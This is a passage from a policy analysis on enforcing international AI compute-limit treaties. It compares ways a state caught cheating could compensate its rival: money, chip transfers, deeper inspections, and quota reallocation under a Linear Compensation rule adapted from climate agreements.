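The necessary payment roughly doubles in the first 18 months. At month 18.9 it reaches 1.5, the most a violator would pay, so penance and the threat to race stop deterring violations on the same day. The advantage of penance over the threat is that the victim wants to go through with it. At month 12, a victim that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting the race, but at least 3.64 by accepting payment and resuming restraint.

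A treaty that fixed the payment at signing could therefore fail long before month 18.9. For example, a payment of 1.0 would deter cheating at month 6 but not at month 12. The payment would have to rise with the stock of chips or start close to the most a violator would accept.

The last workable date depends heavily on the assumptions. If a country needs two months to restart its program after an alarm, the date falls to month 10.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start at all. Rivals with similar computing power have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. Rules that bring rivals closer to equal computing power could therefore undermine the punishment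 meant to protect those rules.

These dates may overstate some of the pressure, because the model assumes that the secret program's chips are already in place. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so inspectors would have longer to notice a violator that had to build one first. They would not have that extra time if a government diverted chips it already owned.

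Gan also points out that the model doesn't prove that being overtaken is decisive. In the example, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen systems but then slows down because it has nobody left to learn from. After the scheduled restart, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. A breakout is final only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the violator can use it to disable the other side's program. Otherwise, the victim could still collect compensation after the window had closed, although the violator would be bargaining from a stronger position.

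Tan proposes windfall clauses, under which the winner of the race gives part of its gains to the loser, and shows that a large enough share removes the incentive to deploy too early. This resembles a transfer made after a decisive breakout. But a country as dominant as the winner Tan describes could probably ignore the clause, so it would be least reliable when the loser needed it.

### How a head start shrinks the payment

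In Gan's game, a violator caught in time loses the benefit of having started early, and the race resumes on even terms. In another simple model, the violator keeps some of that benefit. This model comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building them into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could prove how the owner had used the chip, or block forbidden uses.

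Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two powers would keep an agreement that such chips could verify. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Once one side discovers that the other has cheated, both race without limits. Cheating doesn't pay if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) < 1.

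Suppose winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and an unrestrained race has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement is then stable as long as the cheater's chance of winning stays below about 74 percent (the main text rounds this to 75). Aarne and Petrie think chips that quickly reveal cheating could keep the cheater's chance well below that threshold.

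The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the result holds only if the cheater's chance of winning stays below about 56 percent. A higher risk of catastrophe raises this limit, which goes back up to about 75 percent when the risk is 33 percent.

This punishment too is open to the forgiveness temptation. If the cheater has a 60 percent chance of winning when the other side finds out, racing is worth 0.81 to the cheater and 0.54 to the victim, while going back to the agreement is worth 1 to each. Aarne and Petrie don't consider payments, but their numbers imply how large one could be, if the cheater would otherwise race with its head start:

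| Cheater's chance of winning | Value of racing to the cheater | Most it would pay to resume the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.945 | 0.055 |
| 74% | 1.00 | 0 |

Even a head start that is far from decisive thus reduces what the victim can collect. The victim could collect only about a sixth as much from a violator with a 70 percent chance of winning as from one with even odds. To collect the full amount, the victim has to discover the breach early or first make the violator give up its gains, for example by destroying the model it trained in secret.

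For the same reason, the design of the chips matters. If the chips only report violations, the victim can abandon the limits as soon as it learns of one, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50 percent. If the chips also enforce the rules, cheating is harder, but a state that finds a way around them may build a larger lead while its rival's chips remain locked. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, although its collapse could start a very fast race, since both sides would have large stocks of unrestricted chips.

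The model makes the threat of racing too credible because it treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. The victim then has nothing to lose by joining the race, so the model leaves out the reluctant victim of the previous examples. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. They say this makes cheating somewhat more tempting, because losing is less terrible. It also makes retaliation less certain, since the victim may prefer defeat to a race that could kill everyone.

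They also briefly discuss recovery from a breach, suggesting that cooperation can resume if the violation has not created too large an advantage, and that the violator could help by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. They worry that one secret data center may mean there are others. A violator that has compensated the victim for the cluster inspectors found could still be running another, and the time left to respond to it would already be running out.

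## What could a violator of AI limits hand over?

When inspectors find a hidden cluster, the violator has chips it should have declared, perhaps a half-trained model, and whatever its engineers have learned. Giving these up only puts the violator back where it would have been if it had complied. If that were the only penalty, a government could cheat knowing that it would lose nothing if caught and gain if not. For penance, the violator must also give up something beyond these that the victim wants.

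A good payment also shouldn't make AI more dangerous, and the victim needs a way to check that it has arrived in full. It helps if the victim can return the payment, in case the accusation turns out to be false. It helps too if the payment cancels the lead the violator gained by cheating, since a violator that keeps its lead has less reason to pay.

### What existing proposals prescribe after a violation

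The most detailed draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). A government that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the coalition's Executive Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, restrict the violator's AI activities, make it relinquish AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military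 strikes. These actions end when, for example, the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, or the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips.

Relinquished hardware could serve as penance if it went to the victim, but the draft doesn't specify who would get it. The Council also starts with only two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus for any proactive decision, so either could presumably prevent an order to relinquish hardware by blocking a finding against itself. The other would then be freer to attack the violator's data center than to collect chips from it, because Protective Actions don't need the Council's advance approval, although the draft reserves them for a last resort.

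Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, computing power built after the deal would be destroyed if the whole deal broke down, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new chips. Alternatively, both could build in third countries, with American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. If both sides lose their new chips, the victim has the same reason to overlook a breach as under a threat of mutual racing. If only the violator loses them, the punishment is one-sided, but the victim still receives no compensation.

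Other proposals are mostly about catching violations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list reciprocal non-compliance, sanctions, attacks and technical enforcement as possible responses. They also advise caution with monitoring tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would have regulators seize illicit chips or fine data centers. They compare this to collecting back taxes, which suggests the money would go to the authorities. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, study transfers of chips and knowledge between states as agreements in their own right, not as remedies for a breach.

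None of the responses in these proposals names the victim as a recipient. Several could become penance with small changes, though, because a treaty that already provides for fines or surrendered hardware only needs a clause giving them to the victim.

### The candidates compared

| What the violator gives up | Does the victim gain? | Does AI risk rise? | Can the victim check it? | Is it reversible? | Does it cancel the lead? |
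|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | No | Easily | Yes | No |
| Chips, by transfer | Yes, if it can trust them | Only if the legal total grows | Yes, with a register | Yes, but chips age | Partly |
| Chips, by destruction | Only in safety | No, it falls | Yes | No | Partly |
| Time, while the victim catches up | Only if it wants to advance | Yes | Yes, with inspectors on site | No | Yes |
| Research or a trained model | Usually | Usually | Only in part | No | Yes |
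| Secrecy, through deeper inspections | Yes, if they reveal enough | No, it falls | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Part of its compute allowance | Only if its own allowance rises | Not if the total stays the same | Yes, on secure chips | Yes | Slowly |

Money does well on almost every test. It works even for a victim that doesn't want to race, and a court or mediator could order a refund. The difficulty is making the payment large enough. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips used as a common unit of AI computing power, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would have cost roughly $310 million, and a fine of that size would hardly deter a government that hoped for a lasting strategic lead. In Gan's model, the payment needed a year into a pause was worth more than a country's own survival. If governments value strategic control anywhere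 near as highly as the model assumes, a purely financial penance would have to be enormous.

Paying money also lets the violator keep its secret model and hidden chips. Money can compensate the victim only after the violator has given up its gains in some other way.

### Surrendering chips

Chips are easier to count than most things a government might want to hide, because few factories can make them and large numbers need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity. Under the MIRI draft, any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each government would register the location, type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would also track new chips from the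 factory to the data center.

The weak point is the existing stock of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only 15 percent, but it looked only for large ones and used public sources. Governments could do better with intelligence services and access to sales records. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The other 1.5 percent of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips.

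Even a much smaller cluster could break the MIRI limit quickly. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 would take about 28 hours.

A violator can break the limit while still far from a decisive advantage. The MIRI threshold is slightly below what developers used for near-frontier models in 2025. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project hidden in the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that's right, there would usually be much more time to collect penance than the 12 months or less in Gan's model.

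The MIRI draft's rules for ordinary chip transfers suggest how a violator would physically surrender chips. The two governments would notify the coalition's technical body at least 14 days ahead and agree on the route, who has custody along the way, and how the recipient confirms delivery. Inspectors could watch the move. Before it, they would presumably have to disconnect the chips at the hidden site and match the serial numbers against factory and sales records. The victim would then install the chips in one of its own declared facilities and add them to its register. Chips that fail or break on the way would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so the violator couldn't report working chips as broken and keep them.

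The victim can verify the chips it receives, but it learns less about any the violator kept. The serial numbers may help, because they could lead investigators to the supplier that diverted the chips and to other chips from the same shipments.

A rival's chips may also be worth less to the victim than to the violator, because someone could have tampered with them and the victim might not want to use them for anything sensitive. For producing secure chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest intensively testing a random sample of about one device in a thousand. Such a sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one compromised chip if the batch contained 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 percent chance if it contained 100. The victim could test a larger sample, or sell the chips to buyers who worry less about tampering.

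This loss of value gives both sides a reason to renegotiate. If a batch of chips is worth 100 to the violator and 60 to the victim, both would prefer a cash payment of 80. The treaty would do better to set a price in advance and let the violator choose between paying it and sending the chips, so that the two sides don't have to haggle during a crisis.

Private ownership also complicates surrender. Most large data centers belong to companies, and the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property for public use. If the United States were the violator, its taxpayers would probably pay for the chips. That may not be a bad result, since the cost would fall on the government that broke the treaty rather than on a company that might have known nothing about it.

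Chips also lose importance quickly. In Gan's example, each country's stock of computing power doubles every six months, so chips that make up 10 percent of the violator's stock today would equal only 2.5 percent of that stock after a year of growth. A penalty set as a fixed number of chips would therefore become more lenient every month, while a share of the violator's current stock would keep pace with the growth.

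### Why destroying chips is a poor substitute

Destroying chips is simpler than transferring them, because nobody has to worry about tampering. Inspectors watch the violator crush or disable the chips, then issue a certificate. Arms control offers plenty of practical experience with destroying weapons under an agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that the United States and other powers had to scrap, though these were agreed reductions rather than punishments.

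Destroying the violator's chips does benefit the victim. Scher and colleagues point out that a government without chips would have to make new ones before it could break out of the agreement, which is slow and hard to hide. That would also give the victim more time to respond. But the victim can't use or sell a destroyed chip, and its gain in safety may be much smaller than the violator's loss.

The temptation to forgive then returns in a milder form. Suppose the chips are worth 100 to the violator, and destroying them is worth 20 to the victim. If the violator pays the victim 30 to keep them, both are better off than if the chips were destroyed. A government that expects to settle for 30 won't be deterred much by the threat of losing chips worth 100.

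The violator's hidden chips were never part of either side's legal total, so adding them to the victim's existing allowance would increase the computing power that the treaty permits. The parties could destroy these chips and take the penance from the violator's declared stock, or give them to the victim and have it retire an equal amount of older hardware.

### Letting the victim catch up

If the violator has already trained a forbidden model, surrendering the cluster doesn't cancel its lead. The violator can promise to delete the model, but a model is a file, and it is hard to prove that no copies exist. One remedy is for the violator to pause while the victim trains an equally capable model.

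The pause is easy to check. Under the MIRI draft, operators have to switch off chips whose use they can't verify, and inspectors or approved devices confirm that they stay off. Letting the victim catch up while the violator pauses is dangerous, because it is a limited version of the asymmetric restraint that doubled the risk of catastrophe in Gan's example. It is probably safer than letting the victim advance freely, since the victim stops at a level the violator has already reached. But the treaty banned models at that level because its members thought them too dangerous to build, and two countries would then have one. A victim reluctant to race wouldn't want this compensation.

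The violator could instead share the model it has trained, which would spare the victim a dangerous training run. Aarne and Petrie describe how secure chips might make this possible. The victim would receive the model in a protected form and run it privately on its own hardware, but couldn't copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or remove the safeguards. The sender couldn't take the model back. They suggest such sharing, possibly at a market price, to keep rival powers equal in AI, not as a punishment.

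Sharing the model has a serious flaw as penance because the violator still has it too. If the violator loses only its lead, it ends up about where it would have been if it had complied, so it risked nothing by cheating. Sharing could still allow for further compensation, since a violator without a head start would give up more to resume the agreement. But a violator that foresees this larger demand won't want to share first.

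It is also difficult to verify that the violator has handed over its best model. The victim can test the model it receives, and inspectors can rerun parts of the recorded training to check that the model came from the hidden cluster, but neither step would reveal a better model trained elsewhere. The violator could also withhold research. A treaty like Plan A would leave little research to share anyway, because it would already require frontier training centers to publish their model designs and their training and safety methods. The violator could offer only what it had discovered in secret.

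Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to transfer knowledge or chips. They think the main obstacle is that the sender may not tolerate the risk of the recipient misusing them. After a breach, the sender would be a government that had just broken a treaty to get ahead of the recipient, so it would probably hand over money more willingly than knowledge.

### Deeper inspections

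A violator could accept deeper inspections, which would burden it and make later cheating easier to catch. The MIRI draft's "challenge inspections" let a team visit a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously. As penance, the violator could give up its veto over these inspections for a few years, accept more visits, or admit permanent inspectors.

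It could also accept more monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

The equipment needs more research before anyone can rely on it, but whistleblower programs and interviews could start fairly soon. Interviews with the people who built the hidden cluster would be especially useful, because they may know whether there is another.

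Better detection can partly replace other kinds of payment. If deeper inspections a year into Gan's pause raised the chance of catching a cheater in time from 38 to 60 percent, and nothing else changed, the payment needed to deter cheating would fall from 1.14 to about 0.47. Third countries, which share the risk from a hidden project but receive no compensation, would also benefit.

The first few inspections after a breach may only restore the victim's earlier confidence. To count as penance, inspections have to go further or last longer than is needed to restore it.

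The harm to the violator is harder to control. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between openness and security, which Harack and colleagues consider the central political problem for some AI agreements. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also use large computer systems, and inspectors looking for a forbidden training run might learn what else those systems do. They would certainly learn where the chips are. Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips in declared facilities has the advantage of letting other countries watch and strike them more easily in a crisis. A government that has just admitted to cheating would have particular reason to worry about that.

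Inspections are therefore hard to scale to the size of the offense. A treaty can cut a fine in half, but half a visit to an intelligence agency's data center may reveal almost as much as a whole one. If the accusation later proves false, the inspectors will still know what they saw. An accuser might even want the inspections mainly for what they reveal.

Sensors and secure chips may eventually be able to confirm that a data center is following the rules without revealing much else. The MIRI draft already allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. But equipment that protects the violator's secrets also makes inspection less of a punishment, so more of the penance has to come from something else.

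Iraq's case shows the risk of relying on inspections alone. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM as part of the international response to Iraq's nuclear violations. Iraq did not comply fully with the inspections, which eventually led to Operation Desert Fox, a 1998 bombing campaign intended to reduce Iraq's ability to produce such weapons.

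So intrusive inspection after a breach is possible, but penance also requires cooperation to resume afterwards, and with Iraq it didn't. Iraq had also just lost a war, and nobody could impose inspectors on the United States or China in the same way. Whichever of them broke their agreement would accept inspections only if it preferred them to the consequences of refusing.

### Lowering the violator's allowance

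The violator could also keep its chips but use them less. Inspectors could enforce this by keeping some of the chips switched off. In the longer run, mechanisms built into the chips might enforce the limit.

Changing the rules that Aarne and Petrie's secure chips enforce would require an update signed electronically by every member of a group of "approvers", probably major governments. Each update would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock. After a breach, the approvers could sign an update that slowed the violator's chips by, say, 10 percent. This penance would be easy to measure, and easy to end with a later update that restored full speed.

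Requiring signatures is a problem when there are only two approvers, because the violator has to sign its own punishment. If it refuses, the old rules expire and everybody's chips lock, including the victim's. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules, so that one government can't hold the others hostage. But if one signature out of two is enough, the violator can extend the old rules and avoid the penance. Once the penance has begun, the victim can prolong it in the same way. If an extension needs both signatures, either side can lock all the chips by refusing to sign.

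Each chip could need a regularly renewed operating license to keep running, with each side controlling the licenses for the other's chips. The victim could then withhold a tenth of the violator's licenses without the violator's cooperation. Aarne and Petrie discuss such a mutual veto as a way of giving a government that is falling behind some leverage over the leader. Licensing would also let governments disable chips that have supposedly gone missing. The danger is that one side could withhold licenses when the other hasn't broken the agreement.

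Either system controls only the chips that have it. Older chips would need new equipment, and a hidden cluster would most likely use chips without these controls. A government might also find a way around the controls on its declared chips and only pretend to serve its penance. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take another two to five years to develop controls secure enough to resist capable governments that would face serious consequences if caught. Weaker versions might be ready within months.

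Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found kill switches in four and licensing built into the chips' software in three. Such tools can cut one side's computing power, but a cut alone, like destroying chips, doesn't let anyone else use what the violator loses. To compensate the victim, the treaty would have to raise the victim's allowance by at least part of what the violator gives up.

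## How can compute quota move to the victim without raising the total?

A treaty can compensate the victim with the quota it takes from the violator. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, worked out such a rule for greenhouse gas emissions, called Linear Compensation. They illustrate it with three people who grow carrots in a shared garden and divide the harvest equally. If one of them farms less than her share one year, she farms more the next year and the other two farm less, so the garden still gets the full amount of work that year. Everyone then goes back to the original shares.

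### Linear Compensation

Each party has a target, which is what it originally agreed to contribute, and a liability, which is what it owes in the current period. The two are the same until somebody falls short. Then

new liability = target + (own shortfall − mean shortfall) × factor.

The mean covers all parties, including those with no shortfall. Contributing more than the liability earns no credit.

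In an AI agreement, the contribution is restraint, meaning computing power that a state has but leaves idle. Suppose two states each have 150 units of computing power and agree to leave 100 idle, so each has a compute quota of 50. One of them leaves only 80 idle. Its shortfall is 20, and the mean shortfall is 10. With a factor of 1.5, the violator owes 100 + (20 − 10) × 1.5 = 115 units of restraint in the next period, and the victim owes 100 + (0 − 10) × 1.5 = 85. The violator's quota falls from 50 to 35 and the victim's rises from 50 to 65, while total restraint owed stays at 200. If both states meet these new obligations, each owes 100 again in the following period.

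Heitzig and colleagues assume that the agreed total maximizes the parties' combined payoff. If the penance keeps the total at that level, no other plan can raise the combined payoff, and any plan better for the violator is worse for the victim. This makes the agreement strongly renegotiation-proof, the stricter of Farrell and Maskin's two standards. It also means that the violator can't pay the victim to cancel the penance, which it could do under asymmetric restraint.

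The factor has to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose that leaving one more unit idle lowers a state's payoff by 1 but makes both states safer, which is worth 0.5 to each. A violator that falls short by 20 saves 20 and loses 10 in safety, for a gain of 10. In the next period it leaves 15 extra units idle, and it loses the full 15 because the total, and therefore its safety, stays the same. Cheating leaves it worse off overall if 15δ is more than 10, or δ is above 2/3. Heitzig and colleagues prove more generally that any factor above 1/δ is enough when all parties benefit equally from restraint. For governments with a δ of 0.9, that is about 1.11.

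The victim loses 10 in safety from the breach and gains 15 from the transfer one period later. This penance therefore compensates the victim in full, unlike one round of asymmetric restraint.

If the benefits are unequal, the factor must be larger. With two states it must exceed 2(1 − s)/δ, where s is the violator's share of the benefit from restraint. A government that doubts AI is dangerous might think it gets only a quarter of the benefit. The factor must then exceed 1.5/δ, or about 1.67 when δ is 0.9, so the example's factor of 1.5 would not deter that government. The treaty would have to set the factor for whichever member cares least about the risk.

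Because the response is proportional, a small mistake does little harm. If inspectors wrongly record a shortfall of 2 units, 1.5 units of quota move for one period, and no race begins.

### Why Kyoto's rule was weaker

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, capped the emissions of industrialized countries. A country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall on top of its next target, while other countries' targets stayed the same.

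| Response to a shortfall of 20 | Violator owes next | Victim owes next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Kyoto's rule | 126 | 100 | 226 |
| Linear Compensation | 115 | 85 | 200 |

Kyoto's rule has one advantage: the extra 26 units more than make up for the missing 20, while Linear Compensation never makes up for them. This matters less for AI than for the climate. Lower emissions later can offset higher emissions now, but leaving more chips idle next year doesn't undo a model that the violator has already trained.

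But if 200 was the best total, 226 is too high. For the two states, the burden of the last 26 units outweighs the benefit, so both can gain by agreeing to do less. Heitzig and colleagues therefore expect the parties to renegotiate.

Kyoto's rule also fails against a country that never makes up its shortfall. If the violator keeps leaving only 80 units idle, its target rises to 126 and then to about 160, which is more computing power than it has. But it never meets these targets, so it gains 10 in every period, while the victim must still leave 100 units idle. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites the economist Scott Barrett for the same objection, that a country which misses its target twice can carry the shortfall forward indefinitely. Countries that expect to miss a target can also bargain for a higher allowance in the next period or withdraw, as Canada later did.

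Under Linear Compensation, the victim relaxes its own restraint for as long as the violator refuses to compensate it. If the violator stays at 80, the victim's liability falls to 85, then to about 74, and eventually toward 40. Total restraint approaches 120 instead of 200. The violator still saves 20 per period but loses 40 in safety, so persistent cheating leaves it worse off. The drawback for AI is that the total stays constant only if the violator accepts its penance. If it doesn't, the two states move back toward a race, although more slowly than if the victim had dropped its limits at once.

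Kyoto's penalties also came late. Its first commitment period lasted five years, and nobody could establish a breach until two or three years after it ended (Fujita and Takashima 2016, *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*). The complaints procedure took 35 weeks, or 16 if expedited (Walsh and Whalley 2012). A government with a δ of 0.9 per year gives a penalty seven years away less than half its weight, so the penalty factor would have had to exceed 2, instead of 1.3, to make up for the delay.

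### Agreements with many countries

Linear Compensation extends easily to larger groups. If one of ten countries falls short by 20 units, the mean shortfall is 2, and with a factor of 1.5 the violator owes 27 more units while each of the other nine owes 3 less. All nine gain, so each has a reason to insist on the penance.

The rule needs contributions that countries can adjust in small steps. Many models of environmental treaties instead let each country choose only whether to cooperate, which makes punishment harder to organize. Suppose that when one of ten countries cooperates, it loses 3.5 and every country, including itself, gains 1. If all ten cooperate, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. If one cheats, it gets 9. If the other nine then punish it by not cooperating while it cooperates alone, each of them gets only 1, so they would much rather forgive it and go back to 6.5. By the formula in Fujita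 and Takashima's review, a treaty that relies on everyone punishing could have at most four members in this example.

Barrett proposed a "consensus treaty", which includes every country but asks less of each. In the example, each of the ten countries could do only about 40 percent of what would be best for the group.

In 2008, Froyn and Hovi proposed a better solution called penance-m. After a breach, only a chosen number of countries, m, stop cooperating for one period, while the violator and all the others cooperate. Then everyone cooperates again. The table shows the example's results for different numbers of punishers.

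| Number of punishers | Each punisher gets | The violator gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.5 | Too mild to deter cheating |
| 3 | 7 | 3.5 | Works if δ is at least 5/6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.5 | Punishers would rather forgive |
| 9 | 1 | −2.5 | Punishers would much rather forgive |

With three punishers, the violator gains 2.5 by cheating and loses 3 one period later. The punishers get 7 instead of 6.5, so they won't agree to cancel the punishment. The six other countries would prefer to cancel it, because they get only 3.5 that period although they did nothing wrong. The agreement is renegotiation-proof only because cancelling the punishment requires the consent of the three countries that benefit from it.

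Asheim and Holtsmark extended this result to countries that can choose any level of emissions. In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), they show that if δ is high enough, an agreement can include every country and still require the best possible reductions. Since a long delay before punishment lowers the relevant δ, Fujita and Takashima conclude that countries have to discover breaches early and respond promptly.

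Limiting the number of punishers lets the cheater keep benefiting from everyone who still cooperates. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) finds this effect in a model where players put down stakes they get back for good behavior. The more players keep cooperating after a breach, the larger the reward for compliance has to be. Penance-m reduces this problem by making the violator cooperate during the punishment.

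Penance-m also raises the question of who gets to punish. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* points out that countries will want to be chosen as punishers, since punishers profit. The article proposes dividing a treaty's members into groups of two or three similar countries, with each group punishing its own violators, and shows that such groups can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 1/2.

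For AI, Linear Compensation looks better than penance-m. In the example, penance-m would let three countries develop AI without limits, and all ten would share the danger. If side payments are possible, it would also be easy to persuade the three punishers to forgive the violator. They gain only 1.5 in total from the punishment, while the violator and the six bystanders lose 21 and would gladly pay to avoid it.

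### Where AI differs from emissions

Heitzig and colleagues' proof makes several assumptions, none of which fits AI very well. It assumes that restraint is a public good, meaning that each country's benefit depends only on the total. It also assumes that everyone knows the best total and can see what each country contributed in every period, and that contributions can be any amount, even a negative one.

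AI powers also care about being ahead of each other. In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. A country that holds back mainly gives up the chance of strategic control, which its rival may win instead.

Rivalry alone doesn't make the rule fail, though. Suppose each unit by which one state's computing power exceeds the other's adds 0.5 to the leader's payoff and subtracts 0.5 from the other's. A violator that falls short by 20 now gains 20 instead of 10. The penance moves 15 units to the victim, which creates a gap of 30, so the violator loses 30 instead of 15. Cheating still leaves it worse off if δ is above 2/3. The two states still have no joint gain from cancelling the transfer, since whatever one gains in position the other loses.

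The calculation fails if a small lead can win a large prize, as in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round, players choose between a safe move, which takes them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which takes them 1.5 steps. Each round has a prize of 4, but the final prize for the race is 100. If 20 extra units of computing power are enough to win a prize like that, moving 15 units to the victim in the next period won't deter the violation.

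The result in the experiment's title is also a warning about penance, because penance deliberately puts the violator behind. In the example, the violator has 35 units to the victim's 65 during the penance, and over both periods it has used 105 units to the victim's 115. If falling behind makes a state less careful, penance could encourage the next breach. A lower factor would reduce this risk, and a factor of 1 would leave the two level but would not quite deter cheating.

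It also matters who uses the computing power. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the danger from AI depends partly on the most capable system anyone trains. With 65 units, the victim could train a larger model than either state could with 50, even though the total hasn't changed. The treaty would therefore need a separate limit on the size of each training run. Scher and colleagues' draft has such a limit but no quota for a country's total computing power, so it has nothing to transfer from violator to victim. A treaty could apply the limit on single runs to everyone and use the quota to set how much computing each country may do in runs below that limit.

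Nobody knows the best total either. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only four name a training limit. The strictest of the four bans training from 10²⁴ operations, and the two most permissive ban it from 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The right limit would also change over time because, as Scher and colleagues note, better algorithms and data will make models trained at a fixed limit more capable.

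If the total is wrong, both states may have good reason to change it, and the violator could propose dropping the penance as part of the deal. Heitzig and colleagues show that the victim doesn't have to accept this. Suppose both states would be better off with a total quota of 120 instead of 100, and the violator suggests 60 each. The victim can propose the same total with the penance still in force, which gives the violator 45 and the victim 75. That is still better for the violator than the 35 it would have under the old total. So the parties can correct the total without cancelling the penance, and the agreement remains weakly renegotiation-proof.

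### Hidden shortfalls and empty quotas

One practical limit on the transfer is harder to get around. The formula needs a number for each country's shortfall, and at present no instrument could reliably supply it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that neither meters built into chips nor cryptographic proofs of what a training run involved are yet good enough for governments to rely on.

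If inspectors catch only some violations, the factor must be larger to make up for the ones they miss. When both states benefit equally and inspectors detect a violation with probability β, the factor must be above 1/(βδ). In Gan's example, the chance of detection one year into the pause is 38 percent. With a δ of 0.9, the factor must then be about 2.9, and the violator would lose 29 of its 50 units of quota for a shortfall of 20.

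Heitzig and colleagues suggest better monitoring, longer periods, or basing liabilities on earlier periods for which the data are complete. The last two would delay the penance, which is risky when the response window is short. A small shortfall can also be disproportionately dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to monitor even small clusters if these could run catastrophically dangerous models. A formula based on the amount of computing power would treat running such a cluster as a minor violation.

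A violator also can't lose more quota than it has. Countries in an emissions market can owe very large reductions because they can buy permits from others, but a state with a quota of 50 can give up at most 50. Under the formula with a factor of 1.5, it would have to give up more than 50 for any shortfall above about 67. A state that used all its computing power would have a shortfall of 100 and would have to give up 75 units.

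Heitzig and colleagues designed a version of the rule for such cases. It sets a minimum liability for each country and scales down the violator's extra burden to keep the total constant. Whether this version deters cheating depends on how the treaty divides the targets. Heitzig and colleagues tested it in a climate model with 12 world regions. With one division, none of the 4,095 possible groups of regions could gain by falling short, but with a more equal division, some groups of industrialized regions could. When they changed their assumption about how countries share the costs, both divisions failed.

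In the two-state example, taking a violator's whole quota for one period deters shortfalls of up to 90 units if δ is 0.9 and inspectors catch every violation. If they catch only 38 percent of violations, the limit falls to about 34 units.

A stricter treaty leaves even less quota to take. If each state had only 10 units instead of 50, losing all of them for one period would deter shortfalls of up to 18 units, even with perfect detection. Taking the whole quota for three periods would raise this to about 49, but the violator would have no AI computing power for all that time. Under strict limits, quota can cover only small breaches, and larger ones would also require money or some other compensation.

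## What would make a guilty violator pay instead of walking out?

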